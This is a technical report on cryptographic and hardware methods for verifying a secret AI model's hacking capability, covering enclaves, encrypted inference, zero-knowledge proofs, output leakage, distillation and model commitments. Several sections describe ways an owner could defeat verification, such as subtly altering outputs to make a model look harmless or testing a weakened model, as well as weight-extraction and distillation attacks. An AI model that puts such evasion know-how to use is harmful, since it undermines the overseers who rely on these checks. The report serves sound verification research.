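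At the end of the hacking test, each party would hold one share of the yes-or-no answer, and they would combine the shares to reveal it. Neither would have seen the other's secret or any intermediate result. Bluemke and colleagues point out that this method can also serve as flow governance, because the parties who hold the shares can jointly control what happens to the information.

These methods are extremely slow and require large amounts of data. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models under secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest conventional model they handled had 13 billion parameters. A system called SIGMA ran it in 2024, and no system had run a larger one by July 2026. SIGMA needed about 38 seconds and 19 gigabytes of messages for each pass through the model, which produces one token, plus some 419 gigabytes of random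 material prepared in advance. PUMA, an earlier system that uses three servers, took about five minutes to generate a token with a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Das and colleagues put each further token at 164 seconds. At that rate, if each of the 40 hacking tasks took 100,000 tokens, PUMA would need about 21 years to run them one after another, or six months to run them all at once.

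Recent gains are modest by comparison. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports processing a 128-token text on BERT-large, a small language model from 2018, in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for SIGMA. Das and colleagues estimate that running a 70-billion-parameter model privately would add an overhead of three to five orders of magnitude. Hiding the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty, since *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reached 70 billion parameters with a protocol for models whose weights are already public.

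Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that the parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. An owner who reported 99 instead of 98 in the example above would change the answer from 85 to 86, and the verifier would not notice. Misreporting a number at the last step could turn a yes into a no. Stronger protocols detect such changes but need considerably more computing resources, and only four of the systems assume that a party might cheat in this way.

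### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If the verifier encrypts 5 and the owner multiplies the encrypted number by 17, the verifier decrypts the result and gets 85. The owner sees neither 5 nor 85. The parties exchange far fewer messages than in secure multi-party computation, but the calculation takes much more computing power.

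This division of labour looks well suited to the hacking test. The owner keeps the unencrypted weights on its own computers, the verifier sends encrypted tasks, and the owner's computers return encrypted answers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with an encryption scheme called CKKS, which calculates with approximate numbers and packs many of them into each encrypted message.

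CKKS has two main complications. First, every multiplication uses up some of an encrypted message's capacity for further multiplications. The owner's computer can restore that capacity without decrypting anything, but this step, called bootstrapping, is slow and adds small errors. Second, CKKS can't directly compute exponentials, square roots or divisions, which language models use throughout. Programmers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only within an expected range, so they must first measure how large the model's internal values get.

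Fan and colleagues' system took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one H100 GPU, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a 128-token prompt to 85.3 seconds on one GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight. Much of this progress comes from better engineering. On a smaller model and a single A100 GPU, the *TurboFHE* software ran 24.5 times faster than the published result for the method it implements.

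Those times are for reading about a hundred words, but a model attacking a mock web server has to write thousands of commands and read the replies. Das and colleagues list an earlier homomorphic encryption system that took 52 seconds per generated token when handling 32 queries together, and about 28 minutes per token when handling one.

Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they don't try to keep its weights secret from the client. The hacking test can't assume that the owner is honest, and it has to keep the weights secret. The owner could run a weaker model on the encrypted tasks, and the verifier would decrypt a genuine result from the wrong model. The owner would also be returning a message that only the verifier can read. It would need assurance that the message contains only a yes or no, so the scoring would also have to be done under encryption.

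### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof addresses the cheating that most private-inference systems assume away. The closest match to the hacking test is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving that a hidden model gets a claimed score on particular texts. The verifier knows the texts, the model's architecture, the claimed score and a commitment to the weights. The weights and all the intermediate values stay hidden. Applied to the 40 tasks, the procedure would be:

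1. The owner publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The verifier sends the tasks.
3. The owner runs the model and records every intermediate value.
4. The owner's software generates a proof that these values follow from the committed weights and the tasks, and that they lead to the stated result.
5. The verifier checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

The proof can be short because the verifier checks random combinations of the numbers instead of every number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, sumcheck, which proves that a long list of hidden numbers has a certain sum. Sumcheck is useful because every entry in the product of two tables of numbers is such a sum.

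Suppose the owner claims that the hidden numbers 3, 8, 5 and 10 add up to 26. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* + 5*y* produces all four when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The owner adds the formula's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 11 + 4*x*. The verifier checks that this gives 11 and 15 when *x* is 0 and 1, which sum to 26. It then picks a random *x*, say 7, for which 11 + 4*x* is 39. To justify the 39, the owner sends *f*(7, *y*) = 17 + 5*y*. The verifier checks that this gives 17 and 22 when *y* is 0 and 1, which sum to 39. It then picks a random *y*, say 20, for which 17 + 5*y* is 117, or 16 modulo 101. The owner uses the commitment to prove the one remaining claim, that *f*(7, 20) is 16.

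An owner who claimed a sum of 27 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the random *x*. The owner would then have to defend that value with another false formula, and the final check against the commitment would very probably expose the false claim. Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take only 30 rounds. Real systems use a far larger modulus than 101, which makes it practically impossible for a false claim to pass by luck. Zero-knowledge systems also add random masks so that the formulas reveal nothing. For steps such as exponentials, the owner proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct values.

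This arrangement protects the weights but not the tasks, because the owner sees all 40 when it runs the model on them to generate a proof. The owner commits to its weights before seeing the tasks, so it can't train the committed model to fail them. But the verifier can use the tasks only once, and the owner learns of any unpublished software flaws they contain. The proof also applies only to the committed model, which may not be the owner's best.

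### How fast the proofs have become

Two projects from 2024 introduced this approach to auditing, with much smaller models. In ZKAudit, by Daniel Kang and co-authors, a model's owner publishes commitments to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. Kang's team demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Tobin South and co-authors proposed attaching proofs to published benchmark results, so that a customer could confirm that a model with secret weights achieved its stated accuracy or fairness on public test data.

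Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs need a lot of computing resources. AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The owner also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single step of a common, efficient kind of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof software used a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory across all the layers, which it processed one at a time.

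In 2024, zkLLM could prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in just under 15 minutes. *ZKTorch* (2025) made the method more general: it translates models into proofs automatically and supports 61 common types of layer. Three faster systems followed in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and describes another, Anthropic's FlashProve. Xia and colleagues list the third, a commercial system called Attestable. The table gives the speed of each on a single GPU, though the GPUs and methods differ too much for an exact ranking.

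| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 200 kB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 134.8 MiB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 | about 18.8 MB |

FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here about 16 billion) for each token. Even so, its total size is 30 times that of the largest model zkLLM handled. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organizers' May 2026 summary of a workshop on verifying AI development, still described real-time proofs for leading models as an increasingly plausible prospect for "coming years".

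A one-off test is now cheap. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens with Sable at 6.4 cents, so proving four million tokens in pieces of that length would cost a little over $60. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some information about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose its weights. The owner of a secret model would need a system like FlashProve, whose proofs hide the weights.

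Length is a harder limit. Solberg tested Sable on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works on windows of 1,024. A hacking attempt of 100,000 tokens is far beyond both, and splitting it up would change the test, because the model would work on each part without the earlier ones as input. FlashProve's speed also needs qualifying, because by default each proof confirms only one new token, the model's most likely continuation of the window. An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply, but less strictly.

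The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one people use. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Sable's versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. FlashProve's version differed from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

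*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes this mismatch as a fundamental flaw for commercial services. When the two versions disagree, an honest company can't prove the answer it gave, and that failure may leak information about the hidden model. The problem is less serious for a single test, since both sides can agree to test the whole-number version. The score would then apply to that version, and a small loss of skill could matter if the original solved 20 or 21 of the 40 tasks.

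### Checking only a sample

Full proofs still take many times longer than the computation they cover. Solberg puts the ratio at 41 to 50 for Sable. Song reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-GPU system takes to read the same text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the computation.

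In one protocol, the owner commits to the weights and to every intermediate value of the run. The verifier picks a random value in the model's final layer, and the owner reveals it along with the weights and earlier values that produced it. The verifier recomputes that value, then picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the process back to the input. Following a complete path ties the output to the input. Checking isolated values works badly because two models given the same input often differ noticeably only in their later layers.

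Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. It detected the substitution of a clearly different model, and several deliberate attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. Their formal argument covers an owner that secretly runs another model. They leave full soundness, which is security against an owner that may cheat in any way, as an open problem for language models, because an owner can alter the output in subtle ways that a random path is very unlikely to reveal. Their protocol also discloses the weights along each path.

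The gap matters a great deal in the hacking test. A company that cuts costs by running a cheaper model changes nearly all of the computation, so a few checks will reveal the swap. But an owner that wants its model to look harmless could run the real model and change one character in each attack. If the altered token is one of 100,000 and the verifier checks 105 at random, the chance of finding the change is about 0.1%.

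Song's design combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and works on the model exactly as customers use it, but it has the same weakness. With its default settings, an owner could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and Song explicitly does not claim to protect against small changes to the output. Sampling is therefore a promising way to catch companies that overcharge, but a poor defence against an owner that sabotages its own test.

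### Proving that a program has a flaw

An owner could also prove something about what its model has found, without proving anything about the model's computation. For example, if the model has discovered a way to break into a widely used program, the owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows an input that makes the program fail in a specified way, without revealing that input.

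The proof treats the program's run as a long list of steps. It shows that the run began with the hidden input, that each step followed the processor's rules, that every read from memory returned the last value written there, and that the run ended in a forbidden state, for example because the program wrote outside the memory set aside for it. The program and the definition of a forbidden state are public. Each step adds to the computation the proof requires, so attacks that need many steps are the hardest to prove.

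SIEVE, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, funded much of this work. Galois, a software assurance company, built a tool called Cheesecloth and used it to prove that older versions of two real programs contained known flaws. One was Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The other was a memory error in FFmpeg, which processes video. The security company Trail of Bits and academic colleagues worked from compiled programs, without needing source code. They proved that attacks worked on practice exercises for the MSP430, a small processor used in embedded devices.

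These proofs hide the attack, but naming the program reveals a lot. The specified type of failure and the length of the run narrow the search for the flaw further, and Cheesecloth keeps its proofs manageable partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran. These hints are more useful now that AI models can search for flaws. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A rival with a similar model could use it to search the named program and perhaps find the same flaw. The owner could reveal less by naming a hundred programs and proving that at least one is vulnerable, but the proof would be larger.

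A proof of this kind also doesn't show who found the flaw, since a human expert may have found it or the owner may have bought it. The proof can establish that the owner has a dangerous capability, which might be useful for deterrence, but an owner that wants to appear harmless will not offer one.

### Comparison with enclaves

The table compares the methods for the hacking test, with the enclave figures from the previous section.

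| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model | Does the owner see the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | the chip's maker, and the security of the machine | under 5% extra on an H100 | about a trillion parameters, by memory size | no |
| Secure multi-party computation | usually, that the owner follows the protocol | about 38 seconds and 19 gigabytes of messages per token | 13 billion parameters | no |
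| Homomorphic encryption | that the owner runs the agreed model | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight GPUs | 8 billion parameters | no |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | the cryptography | roughly 70 to 90 times ordinary running time | 400.7 billion parameters | yes |
| Sampled proof | that the owner cheats only on a large scale | milliseconds per proof | 7 billion parameters | yes |

Only the enclave can currently hide both the tasks and the weights of a large model. Secure multi-party computation could in principle do the same, and its stronger form would also prevent cheating, but it is currently far too slow for long hacking tasks. Full zero-knowledge proofs are the only method in the table that can handle a model of several hundred billion parameters without trusting the owner or the chipmaker. They may soon be a realistic choice for a verifier willing to use up its 40 tasks, once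 the proofs can cover longer texts.

An enclave and a zero-knowledge proof could also be used together. The enclave would test the committed weights on tasks the verifier had also committed to, prove the result, and release the proof with the answer. An owner that broke into the enclave could still steal the 40 tasks and forge an attestation, but it could not produce a valid proof of a false score.

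## What an answer gives away

Enclaves and cryptographic protocols hide the weights and the tasks while the test runs, but they don't limit what the verifier can work out from the result. OpenMined gives the example of a teacher who calculates the average age of 1,000 students under encryption, so he never sees anyone's age. The average is 27. He then repeats the calculation without one student and gets 26.98. The ages add up to 27,000 the first time and about 26,953 the second, so he can work out that the missing student is about 47, even though the encryption worked both times.

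The same subtraction works on the hacking test. A verifier who gets the model's score on all 40 tasks, and then its score on 39 of them, learns whether the model solved the one left out. Output privacy therefore depends on how much each answer reveals and how many answers the verifier gets.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures the size of an answer in bits. One bit is the information in a yes or no when both were equally likely beforehand. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

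| What the verifier receives | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model solved at least 20 tasks | 2 | 1 bit |
| The score out of 40 | 41 | about 5.4 bits |
| A list of which tasks it solved | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| The full text of 40 attempts, at 100,000 tokens each | vastly more | about 66 million bits |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all equally likely at every step. Real text is far more predictable, so it carries much less information. A yes-or-no answer also carries less than its maximum of one bit when it is predictable. If the verifier is already 90% sure that the model can solve 20 tasks, the answer provides only 0.47 bits on average.

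A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up eight trillion bits, so yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, could never realistically reveal the weights. But a single answer can still do a lot of damage. If the verifier asks whether the model can break into the current version of a particular web server, a rival who sees a yes learns that an attack exists and where to look for it.

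The damage also depends on what the recipient already knows. OpenMined describes how Netflix released film ratings without users' names, and researchers identified some of the users by matching the ratings with public ones on IMDb. Similarly, a verifier that has run the 40 tasks on the owner's older, published models knows roughly which tasks are easy, and could guess much of the list of solved tasks from the score.

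### Repeated questions

Several one-bit answers can together reveal an exact score. Suppose the model solved 23 of 40 tasks. The verifier asks whether it solved at least 20 (yes), 30 (no), 25 (no), 22 (yes), 23 (yes) and 24 (no), which leaves only 23. Each question roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so six are enough to find any score. If the verifier can also choose which tasks a question covers, 40 questions about one task each reveal exactly which tasks the model solved.

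An owner can prevent this with a query budget, a limit on the number of questions. Three yes-or-no answers reveal at most three bits of information, whatever the verifier asks. Allied governments have to share one budget, because they can pool their answers.

Agreeing on a fixed list of questions in advance is stricter, because the verifier can't choose each question based on the last answer. If the verifier can ask only whether the model solved at least 10, 20 and 30 tasks, there are four possible results, or two bits. Finding the exact score with thresholds chosen in advance would take all 40 thresholds. A fixed list also solves the problem that a refusal can reveal an answer. An owner who answers the question about 20 tasks and then declines the one about 30 has probably given away the second answer too.

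### Adding noise to the answer

An owner could also allow more questions but make the answers slightly random. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* presents differential privacy as the main technical tool for output privacy, because it puts a strict upper limit on how much anyone can infer about a single data point. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea in 2006. A procedure *M* that turns data into an answer is ε-differentially private if

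Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every pair of data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and every set *S* of possible answers. In other words, changing one record can't make any answer more than e^ε times as likely. When ε (epsilon) is 0, the answer reveals nothing about the data. When ε is 1, the factor is 2.72. OpenMined puts this in terms of a patient deciding whether to join a medical study. If the factor is 2, taking part can at most double the probability of any later event, such as a rise in the patient's insurance premiums.

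The simplest method for a yes-or-no question is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The test machine works out the true answer, then reports it with probability *p* and the opposite with probability 1 − *p*. Under the definition, these two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the largest allowed *p* is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73, so the machine gives the verifier the wrong answer about 27% of the time.

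Protecting one bit this way makes the answer much less informative. A verifier who was 90% sure that the model could solve 20 tasks would still be 77% sure after hearing "no". The machine must also draw the random number in a way that both sides can check, because an owner who controlled the draw could always pick the convenient answer and claim it was random.

Privacy losses add up across questions. If the machine answered the same question five times with fresh noise, the total ε would be 5, and the majority answer would be right 88% of the time. The machine could store its first noisy answer and repeat it, but the verifier could then ask a slightly different question, about 19 or 21 tasks. Owners of sensitive data therefore set a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε, much like a query budget.

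The amount of noise needed depends on what counts as one record. Randomised response treats the whole model as the record, so it has to hide the fact that the verifier wants to know. Hiding the result of a single task takes much less noise, since one task changes the score by at most 1. At ε = 1, the standard method adds a random number to the score, and 95% of the time that number is between −3 and 3. The noise would almost never push the score of a model that solved 35 tasks below 20, but it would do so half the time for a model that solved exactly 20.

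This noise would hide whether the model solved task 17, but not that the model is good at hacking, because all 40 results depend on the same ability. Differential privacy is meant to reveal such general patterns. It works well for questions about large sets of records, such as how many of a million stored conversations include a request for help with an attack. Randomly changing that count by a few would protect any single conversation and barely affect the total. For the hacking test, allowing only a short list of questions is better protection.

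### What a model's own output reveals

The verifier can learn far more if it receives the model's output instead of a verdict on it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted weights through ordinary API access. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights to give a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the internal list had only two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. The researchers sent random prompts and counted how many lists of scores they could collect before new ones became mixtures of the old. For one open model, this happened at 2,048, which is the length of its internal list.

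The same lists of scores also reveal the table, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and they also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only one layer, and it needed numerical scores that the people running a hacking test have no reason to release.

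Plain text can still reveal a model's approximate size, which many companies keep secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of facts. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, some as obscure as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist, and calibrated the scores on 93 models of known size. The resulting estimates have a 90% margin of about a factor of three in either direction. Models that give the same wrong answers about rare facts are also likely to be related. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gets a lower limit on size from how well a model continues well-known texts. A verifier who could choose the prompts and read the replies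 could run either test while claiming to investigate a question about hacking.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model owners worry most about distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The copier doesn't need the original weights, because its own model learns to produce similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

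One campaign in the September report closely resembles the hacking test. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wrote hacking challenges based on public lists of software flaws. They first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because its safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results. They then collected solutions from another American company's leading model. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking, apparently because general reasoning carries over.

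In a 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. It is less clear how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. The American think tank SCSP points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that benchmark scores can't show which gains come from copying and which from China's own engineering.

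Companies try to prevent copying by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning and showing customers only a summary. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this defence on mathematics problems. They used a weak model to expand the summaries into full-length reasoning, then trained a small model on this expanded reasoning. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the small model did about as well as one that had learned from the full hidden reasoning. The result held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The copies had only three billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same for hacking, but an owner should be cautious about releasing even a summary of each attack.

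The number of exchanges matters too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a copier by its query budget (the total number of calls to the model) and its data budget (the number of different prompts). In the hacking test, both could be 40. The full records of 40 attempts would total about four million tokens, while the American agencies describe campaigns that took billions. Those records would expose the model's particular methods of attack but would probably be too few to copy its general ability. However, Anthropic reports significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, without giving a number.

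Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the data that copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. But some defences would interfere with testing. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers, and a verifier who sends many similar hacking tasks through an API looks much like a copier. The enclave test avoids this conflict because the model's text never leaves the machine.

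### Running time and cost

Even a one-word answer comes with other information, such as how long the test took. Engineers call such indirect leaks side channels. A language model writes one token after another, so the time taken roughly shows how much it wrote, as *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains. If the test moves on as soon as the model solves a task, finishing quickly suggests that the model is strong.

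The size and timing of a model's output can reveal information even when the text is hidden. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an attack that identified users' queries with over 90% accuracy from the size and grouping of data packets. It exploited a common shortcut in which a small model drafts several tokens at once and the large model checks them. Predictable text then comes out in bigger groups. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program with no special privileges estimated the length of a model's output while running on a different GPU in the same server. This second attack worked in six of nine trials on the larger models.

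In the hacking test, these leaks can harm either side. An owner who operates the machine could time each task and learn which ones took the model longest. The verifier could use the speed and the electricity bill to estimate the model's size. Li says such estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but they can still be more precise than estimates from his own 1,400 questions. The number of chips in the machine also limits how large the model can be.

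The usual remedy is to make every run look the same. At the GPU speed in the *Attestable Audits* trial, a 100,000-token attempt takes a little over eight minutes. The machine could give every task nine minutes, keep the processors busy throughout, and release the answer after exactly six hours. This wastes some computing time, but not much for a single test. The parties could also agree on a flat fee.

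### What a question reveals about the verifier

The verifier's questions give information away too. If it asks about attacks on power stations, the owner learns that the verifier is worried about its electricity grid. If it sets the threshold at 20 tasks, the owner learns roughly what level of skill it considers dangerous. A question about one obscure program may show that the verifier already knows of a flaw in it.

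The distillation campaigns show how much an owner can learn from the requests it receives. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and could see which skills each company was trying to copy. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The requests also exposed other people's secrets. According to the September report, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras. Another request contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

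An enclave would have hidden the contents of those requests, just as it hides the 40 tasks. But the owner still has to approve the question, so it normally has to know what it is approving. The two sides could agree on a standard list of, say, eight yes-or-no questions about different kinds of attack and have the machine answer all of them. The owner wouldn't know which question mattered to the verifier, but would give away up to eight bits instead of one.

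A better arrangement would let the verifier choose one of the eight questions inside the enclave, which would answer only that question and keep the choice secret from the owner. Cryptographers call this oblivious transfer, and they have protocols that do it without an enclave when the answers already exist. The owner would still give away only one bit, and would learn only that the verifier cared about something on the list. But the owner would have to be willing to answer any of the eight questions.

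## Checking that the right model was tested at full strength

Suppose the enclave has run all 40 tasks correctly and the answer is "no". The verifier knows that one model file, run with one set of tools and one computing budget, solved fewer than 20 tasks. It doesn't know whether the owner actually uses that file, whether the model could have done better, or whether the owner has a stronger model on another computer. Cryptography can largely establish which file the enclave tested. Evidence about the model's full ability is weaker, and testing one model can't rule out that the owner has a stronger one.

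### Committing to a model

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties it must have: hiding, which means the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and binding, which means the owner can't later produce a different file that fits it. An ordinary hash is binding but not fully hiding, because a rival that had stolen a weights file could hash it, and a match would confirm that the file was genuine. The owner therefore hashes the weights together with a long, secret random number.

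In the hacking test, the commitment would work like this:

1. The owner hashes the weights together with the random number and publishes the result.
2. Only then does the verifier send its encrypted tasks.
3. The owner sends the weights and the random number to the enclave, which repeats the calculation and stops if the result differs from the published one.
4. After the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the commitment, the hash of the tasks and scoring program, and the answer.
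5. When the owner later puts the model to work, the machine running it repeats the calculation on the weights it has loaded and signs the result, which the verifier compares with the original commitment.

As with zero-knowledge proofs, the owner has to commit to its model before it sees any tasks. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates a workflow in which the owner sees the tasks first, which would let a dishonest owner tailor its model to the test.

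Without the last step, the verifier knows only that the owner possesses the tested file. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to do that step when the server's code is public but the weights are secret. The attestation shows that the machine runs the published code, which reports the fingerprint of the weights. A certificate links that fingerprint to a benchmark score. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues also blocks any model whose hash doesn't match. Both designs need trustworthy hardware in the test room and wherever the owner uses the model.

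*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes surprise audits for commercial services. The provider commits to a model when it launches the service. For every reply, it also records the scores the model gave to possible next tokens (about one kilobyte per token) and sends the customer a commitment to that record. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, collects a reply, then identifies itself and demands proof that the committed model wrote the reply. This works because the provider can't tell which customers are auditors. If a state reserves a model for its own hackers, there are no ordinary customers for an auditor to pose as, so the verifier would need access to the state's machines or to records of their work.

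Commitments are also very strict, because even a slightly updated or compressed copy looks like an unrelated model. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Sometimes the difference is important, as when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models can safely try attacks. A verifier who checked only the model's name could have relied on a result for the weaker version.

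For legitimate updates, Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secure audit trail that records each change, so the owner can prove that a new model differs from the tested one in only a few ways. But a small change to the weights can greatly change a model's skill, so the verifier would probably want a new test after any further training. The commitment should also cover the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, because the same weights can perform very differently with other software.

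### Tracing the file back to its training

An owner could commit to an old or weakened copy of its model and keep the better one for its own use. Evidence of how the owner produced the tested model would make this harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud asked how a developer could prove which data produced a set of weights. Such a proof would also help a verifier decide what to test, for example by showing whether the training data included texts on writing exploits.

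In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the entire run, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore look for ways to check that a transcript is genuine with less computing.

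One sign is that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Loss is a number that shows how badly a model predicts a text. For any passage in the training data, the verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on texts the model never trained on − loss on this passage

Memorization is the average loss minus the loss on the passage, so if these are 3.5 and 3.3, memorization is 0.2. It should jump at the first snapshot after the model trained on the passage, and then slowly fade. If the developer has invented a snapshot, the jump will be missing. The verifier needs to check only about 1% of the data, and the whole process takes 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

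The developer might instead look for a false set of data that would lead to the same final weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one item changes both, so the developer can't design false data to push the weights in a chosen direction.

The verifier repeats the training for suspicious sections of the transcript, starting from one snapshot and comparing the result with the next. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a section if the mismatch is small compared with how far the weights moved.

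The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs, and others that filled a gap with artificial snapshots. They also detected undeclared computer code mixed into ordinary web text when it made up 5% of one section. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few sections. The method also can't handle reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. That is a serious gap for a hacking model, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models for long tasks.

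A valid transcript also doesn't show that training stopped where the transcript ends. An early snapshot has a genuine training history even if the owner went on to train the model for another three months.

The basic scheme requires the verifier to see the weights and data, which the owner of a secret model would refuse. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already outlined a solution in which the verifier receives only hashes of the snapshots and data. The owner later loads the files onto a computing cluster that both sides have checked, which confirms that they match the hashes and runs the verifier's tests. The cluster has no outside connection or permanent storage, so nothing secret leaves it.

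### Re-running samples of logged work

The same approach can show which model an owner uses from day to day. The owner logs its cluster's inputs and outputs and gives the verifier hashes of the entries. The verifier picks entries at random, and a secure facility runs the committed model on the logged inputs to see if it produces the logged outputs. If the owner used a different model, the outputs will generally differ.

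The number of checks needed depends on how much the owner misreports, and not on the size of the log. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1% of the entries. This works well against an owner who has secretly moved their whole operation to another model. But a hacking operation may take up a tiny part of a cluster's time. If one entry in a million is false, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding a false entry, and a 95% chance would take about three million checks.

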